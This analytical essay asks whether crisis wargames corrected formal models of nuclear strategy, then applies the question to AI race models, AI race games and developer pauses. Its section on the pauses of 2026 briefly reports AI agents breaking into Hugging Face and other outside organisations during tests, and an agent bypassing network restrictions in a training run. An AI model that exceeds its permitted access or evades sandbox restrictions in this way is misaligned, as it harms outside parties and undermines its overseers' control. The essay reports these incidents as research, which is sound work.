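A crisis game can correct a formal model by showing that a quantity in it, such as a payoff or a probability, is wrong. It can also show that the model leaves out an option or an actor, or that people don't choose in the way the model assumes.

Schelling's Berlin games gave theorists a reason to lower the probability that each step in a crisis leads to the next, but they could do that without changing the rest of the model. Schelling had expected an invented crisis to climb easily to the brink of nuclear war, but the officials who played were cautious, and it rarely did. If five steps separate a first clash from nuclear war, and each leads to the next with a probability of 0.8, about one crisis in three ends in nuclear war. If the probability is 0.3, about one in four hundred does.

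The same games also revealed an actor missing from a two-player model of a clash on the autobahn. In that model, Soviet leaders can fight the American column or let it through. But Schelling told WGBH that Soviet teams preferred to use East German troops, whose deaths would not mean war between the superpowers. Representing this option requires a new row in the model's table, not just different numbers, and the new row may change each side's best choice.

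In most formal models, Red predicts how Blue is likely to answer each possible move and picks the move with the best expected result. RAND's three European exercises raised doubts about this account of how players choose, because Red usually matched Blue's last move or did slightly less, which required no prediction. A theorist who took this seriously would replace the calculation with a rule of thumb.

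The record of a game seldom shows which correction a model needs. Red may have matched Blue out of habit, or it may have calculated that matching was the safest reply to an opponent it did not understand. RAND's two Cold War Games pose the same problem. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes their different outcomes to how the players made decisions, but the rules also made a first strike more attractive in one game than in the other. A theorist can nearly always keep the assumption of rational choice by changing the model's payoffs or what its players know, and later theorists of nuclear crises mostly did so.

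### What Schelling took from his games

Schelling published the core of his theory before the Berlin games. Dixit and colleagues trace brinkmanship to two chapters of *The Strategy of Conflict*, which appeared in 1960, a year before officials met to play at Camp David. They cite a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, published after the games, for the same idea, so the games did not make him give it up.

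The theory may have influenced the games more than it was influenced by them. *Berlin Decision Exercise* (1961), a planning paper, recommended such exercises partly because they "emphasize the bargaining relation between adversaries" and the need to communicate. This is very close to the subject of Schelling's book. If organisers design a game to bring out bargaining, the players will probably bargain, so their behaviour is poor evidence that real crises are mainly about bargaining.

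Schelling's early statements about games were hopes rather than findings. In 1960, in passages that Field quotes, he called game theory "badly underdeveloped from the experimental side". He also allowed that rational players might do better than the formal theory predicted, and said that they should then ignore its advice. He was therefore willing to let experiments overturn the theory's recommendations as well as its predictions. The following year, he wrote that scholars would probably use games more if games took less time and energy.

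His 1986 interview is the clearest evidence that playing changed his mind. He described a change in how likely he thought escalation was, but did not say he had revised the theory. He was also recalling events from a quarter of a century earlier.

In a recollection in War on the Rocks, a colleague of Schelling's gives the games a larger role, describing him as a theorist who drew on observed behaviour, from everyday life to wargames. The colleague also says Schelling wrote much of the first draft of *Arms and Influence* as a top secret government report. That draft could have used secret games that the published book did not mention, so the book's lack of footnotes to games would be weak evidence that the games had no influence on it.

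In *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (1970), Daniel Ellsberg wrote that the literature on crisis management by Schelling, Kahn and others was "in part stimulated by" the real confrontations over Berlin and Cuba. Ellsberg had worked at RAND and taken part in its crisis games, so he would have known if his colleagues were learning mainly from them. His words "in part" allow that the games were also an influence, but he chose to mention the crises.

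### A war that neither side wants

In RAND's European exercises, Red would have settled for small gains, but Blue concluded that nothing would deter Red. Formal theorists now represent this kind of misjudgement with private information, something a government knows about itself that its adversary can only guess. The political scientist Robert Powell applied the idea to nuclear crises in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988) and in a 1990 book.

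An invented example shows how private information can lead to war. Blue and Red are dividing something worth 100. Blue makes one offer. If Red refuses, their forces confront each other, with a 2 per cent chance that the confrontation escalates out of control into nuclear war. If it doesn't, each side gets 50.

Nuclear war would give Blue −1,500. Red's leaders may be anxious, in which case war would give them −2,000, or firm, in which case it would give them −500. Only Red knows which. A confrontation is therefore worth the following:

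- Blue: 0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 1,500 = 19
- anxious Red: 0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 2,000 = 9
- firm Red: 0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 500 = 39

An offer of 10 is enough to satisfy an anxious Red, but a firm Red will refuse anything below 39. Suppose Blue thinks Red is 80 per cent likely to be anxious.

| Blue offers Red | Blue's result if Red is anxious | Blue's result if Red is firm | Blue's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
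| 10 | 90 (Red accepts) | 19 (Red refuses) | 75.8 |
| 40 | 60 (Red accepts) | 60 (Red accepts) | 60 |

Blue does better on average by offering 10, as it would whenever it thought Red was more than about 58 per cent likely to be anxious. But one time in five, Red is firm and refuses, and they run a 2 per cent risk of nuclear war. Both would then have preferred an equal split, which would give each of them 50 instead of 19 for Blue and 39 for Red. The overall chance of war is 0.4 per cent per crisis, or about 4 per cent over ten such crises, even though neither side wants a war, misunderstands an offer or miscalculates.

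A firm Red could try to avoid the confrontation by telling Blue that it is firm. But an anxious Red would say the same thing, because being thought firm would raise the offer it receives from 10 to 40. Blue therefore has no reason to believe a statement that Red loses nothing by making. A better hotline would help only if Red could also send a message that an anxious government would be unwilling to send.

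In Powell's models, both governments are uncertain about each other and the crisis develops in steps. As in Dixit and colleagues' model of the Cuban crisis, a government that stays in the crisis looks more resolute. But an irresolute government may bluff by staying in for a while, so the more resolute side may give way and lose.

According to Dixit and colleagues' history of the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leadership had agreed by 25 October 1962 to withdraw the missiles from Cuba in return for an American promise not to invade, though it also planned to look for better terms. The Americans did not know this. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered the deal privately on 26 October, then publicly demanded the next day that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. He seems to have been emboldened because the US Navy had been enforcing its blockade gently and a well-connected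 newspaper columnist had suggested exactly that exchange.

Kennedy's advisers also misread Khrushchev. The gentle blockade had led Soviet leaders to ask for more in the second letter, and the advisers took this new demand as a sign of something more dangerous than bargaining. They thought hardliners had forced the letter on Khrushchev, or even that he was no longer in control, but the Soviet leadership had approved both letters. The advisers' opinions were hardening, and the military was preparing an air strike for the following week.

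Powell could have learned about misread resolve from the history of real crises rather than from crisis games, and the mathematics he used came from economics. In 1967 and 1968, John Harsanyi worked out a general way to analyse games with private information, and economists used such methods to explain why a firm and a union might both lose money in a strike. Averch and Lavin had described the problem of misread resolve at RAND in 1964, but that does not show that later theorists got the idea from them.

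### Perfect deterrence

Schelling and Powell addressed the problem of threats that weren't credible by asking how a government could use the risk of a nuclear war that nobody would start deliberately. In *Perfect Deterrence* (2000), Zagare and Kilgour instead questioned whether theorists should treat such a war as the worst outcome for every government.

The word "perfect" refers to a stricter form of Nash equilibrium developed by the economist Reinhard Selten. Suppose a defender threatens all-out war if a challenger attacks an ally. Losing the ally would give the defender a payoff of −20, and all-out war would give it −100. If the challenger believes the threat and doesn't attack, neither side can gain by changing only its own plan, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The threat doesn't lower the defender's payoff because the defender never has to carry it out. But if the challenger did attack,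 the defender would do better to accept the loss of the ally. Selten's version requires each player's plan to be in that player's interest at every point the game could reach, even those it never reaches. The threat fails this test, and a challenger who knows the payoffs will attack.

Zagare and Kilgour argued that earlier deterrence theorists had been inconsistent, because they treated nuclear war as the worst outcome for both sides and still expected the threat of it to deter rational leaders. In their own models, a defender is "hard" if it would rather fight than concede, and "soft" otherwise. Deterrence depends on how likely the challenger thinks the defender is to be hard, and on how much the challenger dislikes the status quo. More warheads add little to deterrence once the challenger already prefers the status quo to the threatened war.

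This theory fits the games that Pauly studied, in which officials were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. However, Zagare and Kilgour's argument starts from the logical inconsistency and does not depend on the games. When Zagare later compared explanations of the Cuban missile crisis, he judged Schelling's against the accepted history of the crisis, not against games, and objected that it did not fit. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* uses *Perfect Deterrence* to interpret RAND's games, so in that case the theory influenced the interpretation of the games rather than the reverse.

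Powell, Zagare and Kilgour are not known to have given the games as their reason for changing the theory. They may well have known about the games, but any influence is unproven.

### RAND's automated war game

RAND built a much more direct link between human games and models in the 1980s. Its Strategy Assessment System was a war game in which computer programs could replace some or all of the players. The system grew out of a research centre of nearly the same name, which started work in April 1980. The Defense Nuclear Agency and the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which compared American and Soviet military power, sponsored the work.

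The sponsors complained mainly about calculation rather than human games. Davis and Winnefeld explain in *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center* (1983) that American nuclear analysis relied on counts of weapons, stereotyped missile duels and one or two standard scenarios. They cite the analyst Fritz Ermarth, who argued that Soviet planners cared far more about surprise, timing and whether their command system would survive.

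Human games included many of these things, along with the decisions of third countries and practical problems such as a shortage of spare parts for transport aircraft. But they were slow and poorly recorded, and each covered only one scenario, so a team that had spent a week playing one war still did not know what would have happened under other circumstances. The sponsors wanted something as detailed as a game but as fast and repeatable as a calculation.

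RAND considered making human games more systematic. Davis and Winnefeld thought this would take too long and require too many expensive experts. Players also lost interest after a few repetitions and would dislike following many restrictions. RAND instead wrote a Red Agent for the Soviet Union, a Blue Agent for the United States and a simpler Scenario Agent for everyone else. A Force Agent tracked the armies and calculated battle results.

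In the version running by 1983, the Red Agent began each move with a description of the world that recorded who was fighting, where, and which countries had mobilised. It found the closest match in a library of situations that analysts had studied in advance, then followed the instructions stored with that match. These could include looking ahead by playing a smaller game inside the main one, using Red's own model of how Blue would behave. That model could be wrong, so Red might invade a country because Blue gave way in the smaller game, and then meet resistance from the real Blue Agent. The Blue Agent worked in the same way, and a full game lasted perhaps ten to thirty moves by the superpowers.

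Experts disagreed about what Soviet leaders were like, so RAND wrote several versions, which it called Ivan 1, Ivan 2 and so on. The American versions were called Sam. Analysts defined each Ivan by choosing values for nine traits, including these:

| Trait | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Expansionist ambitions | Adventuristic, opportunistic, conservative |
| Willingness to take risks | Low, moderate, high |
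| View of the adversary's will | Conservative, neutral, contemptuous |
| View of the adversary's intentions | Optimistic, neutral, alarmist |
| Willingness to accept major losses | Low, moderate, high |

Ivan 1 represented a Soviet leader who took risks and felt contempt for the United States. If the United States put its forces on worldwide alert, Ivan 1 might see this as the least it could do and go ahead with his plans, while Ivan 2 might be alarmed and change his. If American troops moved to the region, Ivan 1 would take notice too. Using both Ivans let analysts examine graduated pressure without assuming that every Soviet leader would read a step as Washington intended.

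The design allowed all three kinds of correction. An analyst could change a number, add a branch to a war plan, or rewrite the rule by which an Ivan chose. The agents generally followed rules of thumb that their writers thought good enough most of the time, whereas players in most formal models look for the best possible move. The system is therefore hard to classify. It calculated behaviour, as a formal model does, but from rules written by experts rather than from payoffs, so it was more like a set of doctrinal models written precisely enough for a computer to run.

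### What RAND gained and lost

The greatest gain was that analysts could rerun the same war with one thing changed. If an agent did something strange, they could use the computer to find which rule had caused it, then change either the rule or their own opinion of what was sensible. Davis and Winnefeld's colleagues called the system an "assumptions trap". Analysts ordinarily began planning with a scenario, but this system generated the scenario from their assumptions, so an analyst who wanted a particular war had to find the assumptions that would produce it. A NATO planner who expected Moscow to stop after a limited nuclear strike would have had to write a version of Ivan, the simulated Soviet agent, with rules that made it stop.

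Writing such rules seems to have changed some opinions. Davis (1989), in *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents*, used an assessment of flexible response, the NATO strategy set out in MC 14/3, to illustrate how the rigour of modelling could change views about escalation and de-escalation. Here the analysts learned from building a model, without having to watch people play.

But as Davis and Winnefeld admitted, the agents could be no better than their rules, and nobody had a good way to check the rules. In *Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Gaming and Simulation*, Davis (1988) described the field as having no body of acknowledged experts or experimental data. Running the simulation more times does not solve this problem. Even if Ivan 1 launches a nuclear strike in all of a thousand runs, the result shows how Ivan 1 behaves and adds nothing about Moscow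 beyond what its programmers already believed.

RAND also gave up most of a human opponent's ability to surprise. The war plans defined every scenario the game permitted, and the Red and Blue Agents had access to each other's possible plans, though not to which one the other had chosen. They could misjudge each other only in ways that someone had programmed. Schelling had wanted a second team because nobody can list the things that would never occur to him, but in RAND's game the analysts had to think of the possibilities for both sides.

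Even human players can miss important possibilities. Davis and Winnefeld recount that Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, said the navy had played out all the major events of his campaign in games before the war, except the Japanese suicide attacks. Analysts compiling a library of situations in advance would have been even less likely to think of such attacks than naval officers who had spent years playing against each other.

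RAND continued to use human players. Bennett and Davis (1984), in *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis*, reported that learning to use people and machines together effectively was proving difficult. *A Political-Military Game of Protracted Conventional War in Europe* (1990) describes a game that RAND researchers played in 1987. One issue was how hard it would be to end a long conventional war if either side occupied part of West Germany.

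### How much the games mattered

The automated system provides the best evidence that human games influenced a model. Davis and Winnefeld credit William Jones, the RAND gamer who had defended crisis games against Robert Levine in 1964, with helping to inspire both automated war gaming and the Red Agent. Their list of major contributors also includes a Robert Levine, apparently the same man. The analysts who wrote the war plans used games with human teams to explore how a campaign might develop. Some of the system's simpler models could prescribe events based on such games, so there is a documented route from the players' decisions to the programmed rules.

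The theory of Schelling, Powell and Zagare would probably have developed much the same way without the games. Schelling had published his main ideas before the Berlin games, and Harsanyi and Selten supplied the methods that later theorists needed. Those theorists could work out by reasoning which threats were not credible, and could learn from the Cuban missile crisis how one side misreads the other's intentions. Gamers and game theorists also exchanged fewer ideas after the 1960s. Field reports that by the end of that decade, important analysts had begun to lose faith in game theory as a guide to nuclear strategy, so fewer of the people who ran or studied games were trying to improve the theory.

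The games may have influenced theorists more than citations show. A theorist who watched officials back away from every confrontation might choose different problems to work on, even if he never cited the game. That is plausible for Schelling, who attended many games and said they had surprised him. To show that it happened, a historian would need to compare his secret drafts with the game records and find an argument that changed after a particular game.

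Work connecting games and models continued after the Cold War. Paul Bracken, who had chronicled Proud Prophet, and Paul Davis argue in *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling* (2022) that AI in wargames and simulations should help players and simulated agents understand adversaries who act on uncertain information and false impressions. RAND's simulated agents could already act on a false model of their opponent in 1983, but only if an analyst had anticipated the mistake.

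## What AI race models assume, and what players have done in AI race games

Theorists of AI races build formal models, much as Powell and Zagare did for nuclear crises. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the model that later papers usually cite first.

### Two teams and a dangerous prize

In this model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winning team's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

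A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The smaller the maximum ability, µ, the more a team gains by cutting corners, and the more easily a careless team can beat an abler one.

Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and Team B has 1. The teams' choices depend on what they know.

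If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose complete safety. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/2. Because winning is worth s, this adds sε/2 to its expected payoff. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and the added risk in those wins lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. Since s is at most 1, the gain never exceeds the loss.

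If each team knows only its own capability, each sets its safety at half that capability, so A chooses 0.75 and B chooses 0.5. A wins with a score of 0.75 against 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 25 per cent.

If both capabilities are public, A cuts its safety to 0.5, the size of its lead, so the chance of disaster is now 50 per cent. When A's safety is 0.5, B can't get ahead even with no precautions. If A had chosen 0.6, B could have won with a safety level just under 0.1, and B would have taken that small chance of success because A's success is worth nothing to it.

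These figures are for one pair of capabilities. The paper's formulas also give the average risk over all randomly drawn pairs, and show how that average changes with less enmity or more teams. In all three rows, µ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

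Armstrong and colleagues are best known for concluding that information makes a race more dangerous. In their model, complete ignorance is always safest, but public information can be safer than private information. With two teams and both e and µ at 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent if both teams know both capabilities. Adding teams doesn't always increase the risk. When teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a lot, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals.

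The model leaves out almost everything that happened between the teams in a crisis game. Each developer chooses its level of safety once, for the whole race. It can't stop, change its mind after a small accident, or slow down when it sees a rival do so. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others, but they don't model those steps.

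### When firms race and when they hold back

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two later models that relax some of these assumptions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) studied how incomplete information about rivals of unequal capability affects investment in safety. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modeled a race that unfolds over time, so a competitor who waits can learn more about a risky technology before using it.

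In Fudenberg and Koh's own model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which stands for progress in alignment research or institutions, rises at a fixed speed g. While the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms face a constant danger of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's own capability raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's capability lowers them at rate β.

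In the simplest version, the disaster arrives at a fixed rate λ whenever the leader is past the threshold. The table uses α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, all from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, and both firms start at the threshold. It shows how much racing forever and pacing (advancing only as fast as safety does) are worth to each firm, as a multiple of its current profit rate.

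| Disaster rate λ | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Which is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing only |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.40 | Either |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing only |

In the middle row, both firms would do better if both paced, yet they may still race. A firm that slows down alone loses profits without making anyone safer, because the risk then depends on its rival's capability. But if each firm expects the other to pace, neither gains by racing, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, each would.

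Pacing works only if rivals soon detect a firm that speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between building a model internally and deploying it, and rivals can't see the model until it is deployed. For the middle row, their formula gives about 0.2 units of time as the longest delay at which pacing still works. That is roughly how long a racing firm needs to raise its profits by half against a rival that stands still. With a longer delay, a firm can secretly gain enough of a lead to make cheating worthwhile.

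Secrecy is dangerous in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas knowledge was usually harmful in Armstrong's 2013 model. The results are compatible because the models deal with different kinds of knowledge. Armstrong's teams learn how strong a rival is before making their only choice, and a close rival gives them a reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what a rival is doing and can respond. An inspector's report may slow a race if it shows that a competitor has stopped training, but may speed it up if it shows that the competitor is only two months behind.

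Learning sooner that a rival has stopped can make a race harder to end. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop but never restart, and that suspect their rival may be a type that never stops. If the firms trust each other too little, they race until disaster in every equilibrium. At an intermediate level of trust, they may both stop at once or both race to the end. Faster detection can then rule out the equilibrium in which both stop, because each firm is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop. Once detection is fast enough, stopping first is safe again, and that equilibrium is restored.

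*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. This can be rational if, for example, reaching AGI first is worth −1 to a firm and a rival reaching it first is worth −3. The firm would prefer that nobody reached AGI, but if somebody will, it would rather be first.

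Most of these models have only a few players, all identical. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. With that many projects, the outcome may depend on the least cautious one, however careful the average one is.

Some theorists reject the payoffs that make racing look inevitable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents its opponents' view as a prisoner's dilemma between states, then argues that racing endangers the country that races and makes the other side more likely to race. A one-move payoff table can't represent the second effect, because neither player's choice influences the other's. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) adds an outcome it calls a safe loss, in which the rival wins but the loser comes to no harm, and works out how bad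 other outcomes must be before states would choose a moratorium out of self-interest. In Armstrong's model, a safe loss can't occur at an enmity of 1, because a team that hates its rival that much loses everything when the rival succeeds.

### Deterring a rival by threatening sabotage

A state that fears losing the race might attack its rival's project instead of trying to outrun it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues described "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which major powers hold back from destabilising AI projects because each knows that the others could sabotage them. They compared this with Cold War mutual assured destruction. They said they were analysing a situation that may soon exist rather than urging attacks on other countries' facilities, though they also suggested ways to make the arrangement stable.

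*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an escalation ladder for this arrangement that starts with cyberattacks, goes on to tampering with a rival's models, and ends with the destruction of data centres or the supply chain for AI chips. States may never need to carry out these attacks if the threat of them persuades states to police themselves. The arrangement can be stable only if each side can see what the other is building and can sabotage it.

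Like NATO's plan for limited strikes, this is a doctrinal model. It can require each side's intelligence services to detect almost every secret project, as an invented example shows. Suppose a state is considering a secret project that would be worth 10 if it succeeded. If a rival detects the project, the rival destroys it and the state loses the 1 it invested. If the probability of detection is v, the project's expected value is 10(1 − v) − v, which is negative only if v is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. A larger prize would raise this threshold. Harsher punishment would lower it, but would also make the threat less credible, because the saboteur would have more reason to fear retaliation. Zagare and Kilgour raised that problem about nuclear threats.

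*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formal reason to doubt the comparison between AI races and nuclear deterrence. In a nuclear standoff, let V be the value of a successful first strike, π its chance of success, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the loss from acting whether or not it succeeds. Striking is worthwhile only if V is greater than [I + (1 − π)D]/π. With D = 100 and I = 1, V must exceed about 12 if the chance of success is 90%, and 910 if it is 10%. A country that is sure to be able to retaliate can therefore wait rather than strike first.

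The paper argues that nobody can safely wait in an AGI race. The leader can dominate a follower who is unable to retaliate if the leader's AI does what the leader wants, and both are ruined if it doesn't. By this reasoning, even a frightening accident should do little to slow the race, because learning that AI is more dangerous makes both waiting and racing look worse.

Sabotage might supply the missing retaliation, but it would have to come before the rival's project succeeds, whereas a submarine can fire after its country has been destroyed. Saboteurs would have to act on evidence about how close the project is, and a government that overestimates a rival's progress may attack a project that was no threat. RAND's Blue teams often misjudged Red in similar ways in 1964, so mutual assured AI malfunction would be a good subject for a crisis game with two separate teams.

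### An AI race played for money

Only one of the AI race games described here was compared with a formal model. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and paired them as rival companies. Their race belongs to the same family of models as *To regulate or not* (2019), in which careful developers pay a cost and move slowly, while careless ones move faster but run a personal risk.

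In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If the rival chose Safe, a player earned 1 unit of money for Safe and 2.4 for Unsafe. If the rival chose Unsafe, those amounts fell to 0.6 and 2. The race lasted at least five rounds and from then on had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it averaged nine. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, and players who were level split it. But anyone who won or tied could then lose everything they had earned. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

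The expected earnings for a nine-round race show what these rules rewarded.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe round against a rival who is always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At the lowest risk level, two reckless players did slightly better than two careful ones, so there was hardly a dilemma. At every risk level, a player could gain a lot from one reckless round if the rival stayed careful.

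Players chose Unsafe about equally often when the maximum risk was 60 per cent and when it was 90, and a separate test of their taste for gambling did little to predict how they raced. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 per cent and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices.

The rival's last move mattered more. When two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of switching to Unsafe were about 80 per cent higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it later.

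The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when the researchers excluded first-round choices. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect of being behind was slightly in the opposite direction.

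Fernández Domingos and Han then built a new model with four kinds of player. Two never change their choice, and the other two copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. This model reproduced the broad differences between the three risk levels. It corrects an assumption about how people choose, and its copying rule resembles the tit-for-tat that RAND's Red teams used in 1964. But the researchers built it after seeing the results, so a second experiment would have to test it. It also fitted best when they allowed for a good deal of random behaviour.

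The game also left out the shared catastrophe that most modellers worry about. A player's recklessness could ruin only that player, so the results provide little evidence about how people behave when a rival's mistake could ruin them both.

### Games with governments and companies

Intelligence Rising is closer to the old crisis games. Players act as governments, including China's, and as AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. It began in 2018 as a free-form exercise, and its designers gave it more rigid rules the following year. Facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. An independent interviewer then asked the three lead facilitators what they had seen.

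The facilitators reported that races tended to destabilise the game and that cybersecurity mattered a great deal. They also reported that players often reached international agreements, though these were not always robust. These observations are useful, coming from people who watched many games, but they are much like Schelling's recollections of the Berlin games. Nobody can use them to set a parameter in a race model without knowing how many games ended in agreement and what the players knew when they agreed. The facilitators are not known to have compared their results with such a model.

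The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, used about 25 tabletop games in preparing *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of a race between American and Chinese developers. The games helped its writers think of events and reactions they might have missed, which is the use Schelling recommended. The organisation isn't known to have tested a formal model with them. Because the writers ran the games to develop a story about a race, a game that ended like the story would be weak evidence for it.

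RAND has run the largest series, which it calls "Day After AGI" exercises. Rich Girven reported that by October 2025 his team had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, in two-hour sessions. He counted more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about thirteen people per session. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now refers to hundreds of simulations.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one of the scenarios, a race with China. Participants advised the U.S. president in a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser. They first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within a year. In the second turn, a leading American company said it had passed a test that it believed represented AGI, and asked the government for help.

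Participants disagreed about the same factors that affect the results of the formal models. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder Chinese progress or speed up American work. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. In Armstrong's terms, the first group assumed high enmity and the second assumed low enmity. Participants also disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead, and those who thought it would wanted a more aggressive response.

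A modeller could learn from this that a single payoff for "the United States" leaves out disagreement among the people who would advise its president. That would be a reason to run the model with several values of e, and to ask future participants to give their own value of e. But Predd and colleagues do not list a comparison with a formal model among their findings.

These runs also could not have tested a model of how two states interact, because there was no Chinese team. The organisers announced the Chinese programme and the American breakthrough, and the scenario gave Beijing no way to respond to an American move. The exercise was not a game by Schelling's definition. Six runs give a better idea than one of how American advisers argue, but they can't show whether restraint by one side leads to restraint by the other.

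RAND's other published scenarios are less closely related to AI races. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Robot Insurgency. After it, participants prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, tougher infrastructure and a response plan written in advance. A 2026 report in the series covers a biological threat.

### The pauses of 2026

Because games provide so little evidence, it is useful to compare the models with the behaviour of real developers. In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. *Racing to Ruin* quotes his answer as "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to get.

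The next month, Anthropic weakened its own pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

That summer, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training anyway. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models being prepared for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced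 that the company had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Several models allow for the weaker pledge, but few of them can represent a temporary pause.

| Model | A developer with a small lead takes less care | A developer pauses, then resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Yes, if capabilities are public | No, each team chooses once |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Not directly, but a firm may refuse to stop unless its rival does | No, stopping is permanent |
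| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Yes, if it expects its rival to race | Yes |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | Yes, if it copies a careless rival | Partly, since players can switch to Safe but can't stop |

Anthropic's new condition closely resembles the public-information case of the 2013 model, in which the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e. In the model, a team takes no precautions if it has no lead and all of them if its lead is large enough. Both rules call for more precautions as the lead grows, but the amounts differ, because Anthropic still took precautions when its lead was small.

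*Cooperating against Catastrophe* fits the whole sequence best. If the firms thought in February that the risk was low, the model predicts they would race. If the summer's incidents raised their estimate of λ from 0.3 to 0.7, a pause until safety caught up became a possible equilibrium, though having no pause would have been equally consistent with the model. The model also assumes that both firms would share in a disaster, whereas the incidents mainly exposed each company to trouble of its own.

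A simpler explanation doesn't require cooperation. Suppose a developer would lose 2 units by pausing for two weeks. If it carries on, there is a 5 per cent chance of another break-in, which would lose it 100 units through lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. The expected loss from carrying on is 5 units, so the developer should pause even if it cares nothing about a shared catastrophe and expects its rivals to keep going. On this account, the companies were still racing and paused briefly to fix a problem that threatened their own positions.

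The pauses are therefore only weak evidence against the prediction that a frightening accident will not slow an AGI race. They were short and covered only part of each company's work. OpenAI announced a wider pause in September, after an agent bypassed the network restrictions in a training run, but that pause also followed an incident at OpenAI itself.

In the same month, Amodei called on the industry to pace frontier development, and Fudenberg and Koh note that Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon voiced support. Such statements are easy to make, and a company that meant to race might make them too. It would be better evidence of pacing if a developer stayed paused after fixing its own security because a rival had also stopped, or resumed as soon as it learned that the rival had not.

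## Whether the Cold War lesson carries over to AI races

The case for AI race games relies on an analogy. Models of nuclear strategy left out things that became obvious only when people played out a crisis. AI race models simplify in similar ways, so games should be able to correct them too.

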